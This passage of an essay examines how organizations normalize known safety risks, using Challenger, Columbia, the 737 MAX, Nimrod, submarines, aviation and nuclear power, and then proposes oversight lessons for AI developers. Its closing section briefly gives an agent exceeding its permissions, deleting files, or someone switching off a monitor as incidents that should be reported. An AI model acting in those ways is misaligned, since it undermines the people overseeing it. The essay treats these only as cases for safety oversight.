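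A change in testing then made damage more common. Before each launch, technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joints. From 1983 they raised the pressure in steps so that the putty couldn't hide a bad seal. The air left holes in the putty, and these holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. In the joint at the rocket's nozzle, the share of flights with damage or leakage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew of the connection, but they kept the higher pressure because it gave a more reliable test.

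In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its seals at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Hot gas got past primary rings in both boosters, and heat affected a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol reported that cold had made this more likely, yet concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". An 18-page analysis went up through NASA's levels of review, but headquarters received only one chart, which did not mention temperature.

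On a flight that April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for each of the next six flights. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, though nobody had fixed it. The Commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had written the request, why he had done so, and he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed on January 23, five days before *Challenger*'s launch. Mulloy testified that the entry was an error.

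### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch time. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, because they had no flight experience at lower temperatures. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones.

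Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and the company recommended launching. He told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready, but that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". His engineers couldn't prove it. Boisjoly had seen far more soot behind the seals after the cold flight of 1985 than after a warm one, but he had no conclusive numbers.

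The flight records contained better evidence. The managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals, and damage had occurred in both cold and warm weather. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common at lower temperatures. For the type of joint that failed on *Challenger*, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The joint was at about 31°F when *Challenger* took off, and the seals in the right booster failed. The officials with final authority over the launch had not heard about the dispute because a manager at Marshall had decided not to tell them.

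### How safe people thought the shuttle was

Richard Feynman, a physicist who served on the Commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

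However, the engineers did not all agree. Engineers at Marshall estimated a 1 in 300 chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail, the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management estimated 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's engineers were thus closer to management's estimate than to Marshall's.

Feynman also objected to how officials used the term "safety factor". Erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, so they claimed a safety factor of three. He compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but its builders did not design it to crack. The crack shows that they have misunderstood something, so they cannot be sure that the next one will stop at the same depth.

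### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan began her research expecting to find that managers had broken rules to stay on schedule. After thirteen months, she found that the actions she had thought were violations followed NASA's procedures. A waiver, for example, was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review. Vaughan concluded that the accident "resulted from mistake, not misconduct".

She found that NASA's decisions about the seals repeated the same five steps:

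1. Engineers find a signal of potential danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. NASA formally acknowledges the signal.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. NASA formally accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

If the shuttle returned safely, NASA judged the next warning sign against the damage it had just accepted. The engineers who later opposed the launch had written many of the analyses in which the risk was accepted.

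Vaughan attributes the repetition to three conditions working together. One, which she calls "the production of culture", was a shared belief, built up gradually, that the damage was acceptable. Another was "the culture of production", in which tight budgets, a crowded launch schedule and the habits of the engineering profession made it seem normal to trade safety against cost and time. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more of his day on parachutes than on O-rings, because boosters sank when their parachutes failed and this cost NASA money, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings".

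Her remaining condition is structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure keeps people from understanding a danger even when nobody is hiding it. Everyone who worked on the boosters knew about the erosion, but the signals were hard to read. Damage would appear, engineers would make a change, and several flights without damage would follow. By the time damage was frequent, it had become routine. The formal reviews did not help much either, because day-long arguments at the lowest level were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

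### *Columbia*

NASA lost a second shuttle on February 1, 2003. During *Columbia*'s launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that NASA had handled foam strikes much as it had handled the O-rings. The shuttle's original design did not allow for such strikes, but foam had come loose on most flights for which there were usable photographs. Engineers repaired the damage after each flight, and a safety problem came to look like a maintenance problem. Three months before *Columbia*'s last launch, a large piece of foam hit another shuttle's booster, and NASA flew again without solving the problem. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, and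 managers declined to get them. The board concluded that the engineers had once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

Vaughan had predicted another accident in her 1996 book on *Challenger*. If each mission had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, as the engineers thought, NASA had about a one in three chance of losing a shuttle in the roughly 40 missions between the book and the loss of *Columbia*, so the prediction alone is not very impressive. The recurrence of the same pattern of decisions, with a different part and mostly different people, is more significant, because replacing a seal or a manager would not have prevented it.

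Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that she testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, so the board's finding does not independently confirm her theory. The comparison with *Challenger* depends partly on her, although the history of foam strikes does not.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. Updating the existing 737 was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it spared airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Barkett and colleagues describe how MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations, then became more powerful during development and came to rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed and judged acceptable when it was made.

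Boeing also knowingly delivered aircraft with a broken warning. The 737 MAX had two sensors measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, and an alert was supposed to warn pilots when their readings differed. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, Boeing learned in 2017 that the alert didn't work on most of the fleet and planned to fix it in 2020. Boeing didn't tell the airlines or the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), until after the first crash. It maintained that pilots did not need the alert to fly safely.

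That crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and Boeing started work on new software. The House report revealed that the FAA had also estimated, in an internal analysis, that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days.

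The FAA expected Boeing to deliver a fix within months, so the risk it was accepting was much smaller than fifteen crashes. If the fleet eventually reached 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, fifteen crashes would mean about one for every 10,000 years of service by a single aircraft. At that rate, with roughly 300 aircraft in service during the four months between the first and second crashes, the chance of another crash in that period would have been about 1%.

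An official who believed the estimate could therefore have thought a short wait reasonable, although a 1% chance of losing an airliner to one known fault is very high by aviation standards. There was also good reason to doubt the estimate, because the MAX had already had one fatal crash in its first 17 months, when even fewer were flying, and the instructions to pilots were untested as a remedy. The FAA formally weighed this risk, which it had not done for the gradual changes to MCAS, so its decision is better described as a bad risk acceptance than as drift.

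### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably overflowed during refueling and reached a very hot air duct. The danger came from changes to the aircraft dating back decades.

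The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. It was meant to find hazards of this kind. But Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" (not resolved) and about 30% "unclassified" (not rated for seriousness). The fire hazard around the hot duct was both open and unclassified.

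Several people could have stopped this. At the 2004 handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that its work was complete, and Haddon-Cave found that it had deliberately not disclosed how much remained open. The Ministry's team had left a fairly junior person to manage the project with too little supervision. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. The Ministry's team later dealt with the open hazards itself and rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

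The underlying assumption was that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. When everyone already believes an aircraft is safe, they treat its safety case as paperwork and an unresolved hazard as an unfinished form. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which landed safely. This near miss should have prompted people to revisit the hazard analysis, but it didn't.

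The safety case is a clear example of mitigation theater. It satisfied a requirement without reducing the danger, and it may have made matters worse, because anyone who asked about fire could now be told that experts had examined the whole aircraft. Haddon-Cave thought that a competent safety case would have found the fault and prevented the accident. He recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" to keep the people writing them focused on what might go wrong.

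### Four recurring mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from research on organizational failure and also see them in AI companies. All four appear in the accidents above, though in different proportions.

The most familiar explanation is production pressure, meaning pressure to meet a schedule or budget that makes safety work look like an obstacle. It explains why people would like a fault to be acceptable, but not why they come to believe that it is. NASA chose Thiokol largely because its bid was cheap, and by the mid-1980s the launch rate was rising so fast that a booster manager told Vaughan his office was "getting buried". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The Ministry of Defence was cutting costs and reorganizing while its staff were supposed to be checking the Nimrod. But nearly every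 organization has deadlines and a budget, including those that never have a serious accident.

Industries come to accept known failures partly by treating past success as proof of safety. NASA's 24 shuttle flights were too few to rule out a high risk, as the 3/n rule shows, and the shuttles were coming back damaged. Each flight was evidence that the crew could survive some O-ring erosion, but also that the engineers did not understand what caused it. NASA gave much more weight to the survival. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers could inspect the O-rings only after a flight. The evidence was misleading because by then the shuttle was safely home and their last fix appeared to have worked.

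Structural secrecy is hard to avoid. The shuttle had about 60,000 components, and more than 700 were in the same top category of danger as the booster joints. No senior official could have read every analysis, so someone had to summarize them. The harm came from omissions, such as the effect of cold on the seals or the proportion of Nimrod hazards that were still open. Barkett and colleagues find a related problem at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Operators there had become used to working around small faults without reporting them, so nobody with a wider view could see how the faults might combine.

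Independent oversight might have corrected all of this, but in each case it had weakened. NASA's safety staff depended on the engineers to tell them which problems were serious. The FAA had delegated much of its work on the MAX to Boeing employees, and 39% of those who responded to a 2016 survey obtained by the House committee said they had experienced undue pressure. QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE but did not examine BAE's work. Delegation makes practical sense because the people who build a complicated machine usually know the most about it. The FAA could not have certified the MAX without Boeing's expertise, but it could have kept the most safety-critical questions for its own engineers.

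*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues report that it found consistent evidence of normalization of deviance in all five industries. The problem is therefore unlikely to have been peculiar to NASA. However, the review covers studies that apply the concept, and researchers tend to apply a concept where they expect it to fit. The review shows that the pattern can occur in many settings, but not how common it is or how often it ends in an accident.

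### Did the managers know they were gambling?

Some people dispute that *Challenger* was an honest mistake. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's view that the managers responsible either knew the joints were dangerous or should have known. Much of the disagreement is about which is true. If the managers knew and launched anyway, they knowingly risked other people's lives. Vaughan's theory describes the other case, in which they should have known but had talked themselves out of it.

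Vaughan has good evidence that the decisions looked normal to the people making them. The Commission was shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters, but she found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too. A 1981 NASA document explained that some risk would remain after every precaution, and that engineers had to decide before each flight whether it was acceptable. NASA also delayed launches often, which does not suggest indifference to danger. It had already postponed *Challenger*'s last flight three times, and the engineers who opposed that flight had previously obtained a two-month delay over another booster problem.

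Some of her claims go beyond the record. She writes that NASA broke no rules, but the Commission found that Marshall had not reported the 1985 launch constraint to the next level of management, which NASA's procedures required. She also plays down Boisjoly's July 1985 memo warning Thiokol's management of a "catastrophe of the highest order", on the grounds that "catastrophe" was a standard category in NASA's paperwork. It was, but in the same memo he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which isn't bureaucratic language. When she sent Boisjoly a draft of her account, he objected that "You make us sound like puppets."

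Her theory fits the years up to 1984 better than the last year before the accident. By the summer of 1985, Thiokol had a task force working on a new seal, and its vice president for engineering had written that a leak would be catastrophic. The company's managers thought the danger justified a redesign but not a halt to flights in the meantime. Feynman's view fits this period well. He compared the launches to Russian roulette, which sounds like deliberate gambling, but he also wrote that officials "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion.

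The other cases contain more deliberate wrongdoing. Haddon-Cave found that BAE knowingly withheld information from its customer, and Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. An organization can drift from its standards for years and then conceal that it has done so. Penalties may deter concealment, but they will do little about people who sincerely believe they are following the rules. Those people need someone outside the group to hold them to the original standard.

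### The trouble with studying disasters

Readers of these histories already know the outcome, which can make it seem more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias can affect which evidence survives as well as how people interpret it. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference before *Challenger*'s launch. According to Vaughan, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify, so the public heard from engineers who had been right and managers who had been wrong. The investigators were short of time and searched the documents by keyword, so they found alarming memos without the discussions around them.

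Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather before the launch and gave the correct reason, so the case against launching doesn't rest only on hindsight. But we don't know how many equally worried engineers wrote equally urgent memos about parts that never failed. If there were hundreds, a manager could not have stopped the program for each of them, and the O-ring memos would have been much harder to pick out then than they are now.

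Accident investigations also lack a comparison group. Suppose that five of 1,000 organizations have disasters, and investigators find that four of the five had drifted from their own standards. If 400 of the 1,000 had drifted, then 1% of the drifting organizations had a disaster, compared with about 0.17% of the others, and drift looks dangerous. If 800 had drifted, the rate is 0.5% in both groups, and drift makes no difference. The five investigations would report the same findings in either case. NASA's managers made a similar error when they looked only at flights with damaged seals and saw no effect of temperature.

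NASA also relaxed its rules for the shuttle's main engines, Feynman found, but no shuttle was ever lost to a main engine failure. The agency had at first approved a part for a given running time only if two samples had lasted twice as long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, it set the limit at the running time of the earliest crack, and some officials argued that a cracked blade wasn't a failure unless it broke. Engineers later changed the shape and coating of the blades, which appeared to stop the cracking. If the boosters had held for a few more years, Thiokol's redesign might likewise have fixed the O-ring problem before it destroyed a shuttle.

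One such case can't show how often drift is harmless, and Feynman examined the engines only because the boosters had failed. Vaughan later spent years studying US air traffic control, which the biographical note to Vaughan (2024) calls her "negative case", a system that mostly gets things right.

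## Comparisons between industries: how some have held their standards

Like air traffic control, the US Navy's submarines, commercial airliners and American nuclear power plants are dangerous but have had few disasters over a long period. All three accept some residual risk, and each has lapsed at least once, but they mostly don't resemble NASA in 1985. This suggests that accepting an imperfect guarantee doesn't always lead to drift.

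### Submarines

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thought a pipe joint had failed and seawater had flooded the engine room. In this account, the spray shorted electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but ice blocked the air pipes. Nobody knows the exact cause, and WHRO (2023), a public broadcaster in Virginia, reported that people were still debating it sixty years later.

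The Navy had been warned about the joints. *Thresher* had about 3,000 of the suspect type exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests wouldn't delay the ship. Although 14% were substandard, which suggested more than 400 bad joints in all, the submarine still sailed.

Less than two months after the loss, the Navy created a submarine safety program called SUBSAFE. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, presents it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as a program that worked. SUBSAFE covers only keeping water out of the hull and recovering from a flood. Other programs cover fire, weapons and reactor safety. Leveson thinks this narrow scope makes the extra rigor practical. The Navy aims for "maximum reasonable assurance" that a boat with a burst pipe can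 get back to the surface, so it doesn't have to promise that no pipe will ever burst.

The Navy bases certification on objective quality evidence, its term for a statement of fact that comes from observation, measurement or testing and that someone else can verify. A signed weld record qualifies, and without that record the Navy won't certify the weld, however well it was done. The program doesn't use estimated probabilities of failure, because usually nobody can check them. Under this rule, NASA's managers could not have relied on their estimate of 1 in 100,000.

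The Navy also divides authority among three offices. Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but they can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety office audits both. The technical authority can waive a requirement after identifying the risk, but Sullivan testified that the Navy treats waivers as exceptions. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the space shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any one time, on a list of just over 4,000 critical components.

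A submarine can also lose its certification. Whenever workers disturb a certified part, they must record what they did, restore the part to the standard, test it and sign for it. Significant problems are reported to headquarters within 24 hours. Teams of 20 to 30 people audit the work, and about 80% of each team comes from other SUBSAFE facilities.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat by Sullivan's count, or 15 by Leveson's. It has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, as the US military's media service repeated in April 2026 (DVIDS, 2026). In 2005 the USS *San Francisco* ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One sailor died and the front of the boat was badly damaged, but the hull didn't flood and the crew brought it home.

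Luck is unlikely to explain this record. Leveson's list includes three losses in the 18 years after the Second World War. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about ten more submarines by 2026, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been roughly 1 in 3,000. It lost one. However, the submarines also changed, so SUBSAFE may not account for all of the improvement.

The one loss was the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Less than four years after issuing the SUBSAFE requirements, the Navy had shortened the submarine's overhaul and deferred its SUBSAFE inspections to get it back to sea sooner. The perfect record of certified submarines therefore leaves out one that missed its inspections. Those inspections might not have saved it, since the most likely cause was the explosion of one of its own torpedoes, which the program doesn't cover.

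SUBSAFE's own discipline began to slip in the 1980s. After a run of incidents and poor audit results, a senior review found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had started to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. Auditors had examined only individual ships until 1986, when the Navy began auditing shipyards and its own headquarters too. The Navy had started looking for problems in 1984, before any certified submarine was lost, although the *Challenger* disaster made the review more urgent. Annual training now includes a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

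Objective evidence can also be faked. For 30 years, a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, supplied steel castings for submarine hulls even though many of the castings had failed the Navy's strength and toughness tests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the foundry's director of metallurgy had falsified the results for more than 200 batches. A lab employee discovered the fraud in 2017 after noticing altered test cards. A signed record is better evidence than an engineer's general confidence, but someone has to retest the steel occasionally to check that the record is true.

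### Airliners

Regulators' guidance on aircraft design explains the rough calculation behind aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than that one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

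Since testing can't confirm such a low rate, regulators also rely on analysis and design rules. European rules, for example, forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. The analysis can still be badly wrong. Boeing calculated that a battery on its 787 would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice within two weeks, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded the American 787s and regulators elsewhere grounded theirs. The aircraft stayed grounded for about three months while Boeing redesigned the battery system.

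The power to ground a fleet lets regulators act on a near miss even when the calculations look reassuring. They also need to hear about near misses, which pilots may be reluctant to report. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

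The FAA funded the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power over their licenses. NASA's analysts can call them for details before removing their names from the reports. The FAA generally doesn't penalize someone for an unintentional violation that they report within ten days, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often something happens, and a rise may only mean that more people trust the system.

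When an accident occurs, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. Since 1975, the board has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the manufacturer. It publishes its findings and recommends changes but can't order them.

Airlines had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked to other industries for lessons after the 2010 spill. By 1991 airlines had four or five a year, while flying ten to twenty times as much. The risk per flight had fallen by a factor of about thirty or more. Better engines and navigation contributed, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from reporting or investigation.

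Aviation's worst lapses have come when regulators had a warning and didn't use their authority. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 blew off over Ontario and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the pilots landed safely. The Safety Board recommended changes to the door and floor. The FAA accepted the manufacturer's informal assurance that it would fix the door, and did not order the changes. In 1974 another DC-10 lost its door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Factory records wrongly showed that workers had made one of the fixes to that aircraft. The FAA similarly failed to act when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash.

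### Nuclear power

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities concluded that any one of them could ruin the industry. Within nine months they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its own members' plants. The oil spill commission describes how it worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors. About 20 inspectors examined each site every two years, spending two weeks there and several more on analysis. Many were on loan from other utilities, so they knew what a well-run plant looked like. INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5, and a 5 led to a shutdown. Once a year, INPO's president read all the grades aloud to the chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

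A utility executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) gave the main reason for submitting to oversight by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO): "The industry knows we sink or swim together". Utilities also had a financial incentive, because their mutual insurer charged less for well-graded sites and would have considered dropping any member that left INPO. INPO also reported serious problems to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the 1980s INPO complained repeatedly about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on the job. The NRC shut the plant down, INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

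No American power reactor had another meltdown in the three decades after the Three Mile Island accident, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so the share of the improvement due to the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, is uncertain.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped over. Leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a hole through more than six inches of the carbon steel around it, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the pressurized water, and it was not designed to do that. If the lining had burst and the emergency systems had failed, the core would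 probably have melted.

The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) shows that the industry and the NRC had considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and judged it unlikely, because they expected someone to notice a leak before it did serious damage. Davis-Besse had signs of a leak, including boric acid on the lid and in clogged filters, but nobody followed them up properly. GAO found that the NRC considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

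In 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its Davis-Besse plant shut down for refueling in March. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then compromised on mid-February. GAO found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, yet even that estimate was higher than the NRC generally accepted. FirstEnergy later paid $28 million and admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Slides titled *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* trace the root cause to a focus on production that led to "the acceptance of degraded conditions".

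INPO's inspections hadn't prevented the corrosion either. Its reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell what its inspectors noticed. In 1994, after the advocacy group Public Citizen compared the two bodies' reports on American plants, the NRC concluded that its own and INPO's views of Davis-Besse were "in substantial agreement". But two inspectors who think alike can miss the same fault, just as the software versions failed on the same inputs. After 2002 the NRC required more thorough inspections of reactor lids, and in 2010 one of these inspections revealed new cracks at Davis-Besse before they could cause similar damage.

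### Britain's tolerability framework

Each of these industries decided for itself how much risk to accept. Britain also has a general method, which its Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed for nuclear power and set out for all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below about 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. A risk between these limits is "tolerable", meaning people will live with it for the benefits, provided someone keeps it under review and reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable.

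The last condition, ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), comes from a 1949 court case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel. An employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, an employer accused of doing too little has to prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. The burden of proof is on whoever creates the risk, as it was supposed to be at NASA.

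Suppose a safety valve costs £100,000 and would prevent an average of 0.02 deaths over the 20 years a plant has left. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the valve's benefit is £40,000, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. If "grossly disproportionate" means a cost of more than three times the benefit, the limit is £120,000 and the employer must install the valve. HSE has not fixed a multiplier for all cases, and it expects a larger one where the risk is higher.

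Now suppose the valve breaks after 15 years and the repair costs £40,000. With only five years left, the benefit of repairing it is £10,000. The cost is more than three times that, so the same test seems to let the employer leave the valve broken. HSE calls this argument "reverse ALARP" and rejects it in its guidance for offshore inspectors. Once a safeguard is in place, it forms part of the standard the operator has to maintain. Without that rule, a company could use the test to justify removing its safeguards one at a time, and risk would rise even though the test is meant to reduce it.

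The framework works only if the estimates are honest and someone checks them. The staff who rated the Nimrod's fire hazard "tolerable" were using the framework's terms.

### Whether good organization is enough

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any of these practices could prevent disasters in some kinds of system. After Three Mile Island, he developed normal accident theory, which concerns systems that are both tightly coupled and interactively complex. Trouble spreads fast in these systems, and their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Perrow argued that such a system will eventually have an accident that no one could have foreseen, and that adding safeguards makes it more complex. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of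 the core melted. Perrow thought people shouldn't build such a system if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

Researchers on high-reliability organizations were more hopeful after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids. They found leaders who put safety and performance first, staff who learned from near misses, junior people with the authority to stop an operation, and plenty of backups.

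Dulac and colleagues criticize both schools. They think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, redundancy, when engineers can also simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. Air traffic control is safe partly because planners divided the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. This means it isn't tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, so its safety doesn't refute him. They also point out that one definition of high reliability is based on how often an organization could have failed catastrophically but didn't, so almost any organization qualifies if someone can imagine a failure every second.

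In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. This should have been an easy case for the more optimistic theory, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. There was no accidental nuclear war, but Sagan found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

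Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better. He also found that organizations had played down near misses to avoid blame, which limited what they learned. In contrast, MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls defense "surprisingly safe" and says that no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one readers favor will depend on whether they count near misses or only disasters. The historical record cannot show how much luck kept the near misses from becoming disasters.

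In a fairer comparison described in Leveson's book, Kjellan studied safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar. The best predictor of safety was how much top managers cared about it, and the next best was whether the company had an effective system for collecting and using safety information. Good organization therefore seems to help, even if it can't rule out the accidents Perrow had in mind.

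### What could carry over to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that AI researchers and policymakers had not yet learned these lessons. More recent proposals borrow from them directly. Barkett and colleagues want an AI counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, a no-fault reporting system like aviation's, and outside evaluators whose funding and access don't depend on the developers. Inside each company, they want a safety office that can halt a deployment without being overruled by managers under pressure to release it. They would also require evidence of safety before a deployment advances to its next stage.

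The Navy's way of maintaining certification is hard to copy for AI. A shipyard can replace one valve and retest only what the work disturbed, but the effects of retraining a model aren't confined to one part. The software around the model, including its permissions, monitor and shutoff, is easier to certify. A developer could copy SUBSAFE's narrow scope and guarantee recovery instead of good behavior. For example, the developer might not promise that an agent will never delete the wrong files, but could use test records to show that deleted files can be restored.

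AI developers also know less about how their systems fail. The researchers who studied high-reliability organizations wrote that people there "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Nobody knows a large neural network that well. Barkett and colleagues concede that it is often unclear whether an odd output is a warning or normal behavior. An engineer may therefore not know whether to report one, whereas a pilot knows when an aircraft has left its assigned altitude. A reporting system for AI would probably have to start with easily recognized events, such as an agent exceeding its permissions or someone switching off a monitor.

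California took a step in this direction in September 2025, when it passed a law on reporting critical safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models must tell the state about such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. This requirement is closer to the Navy's mandatory reports than to aviation's voluntary ones. It covers serious events that a company already recognizes, whereas a frightened employee would report an event like the United crew's 1974 near miss only if promised protection.

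Aviation regulators could derive a target of one in a billion because airliners had been crashing at a known rate for decades. AI has had plenty of small failures but few of comparable severity, so any similar target would be largely a guess. Unlike crash investigators, however, people investigating an AI incident can often run the same model again on the same input, provided the developer kept the model and the logs and hands them over.

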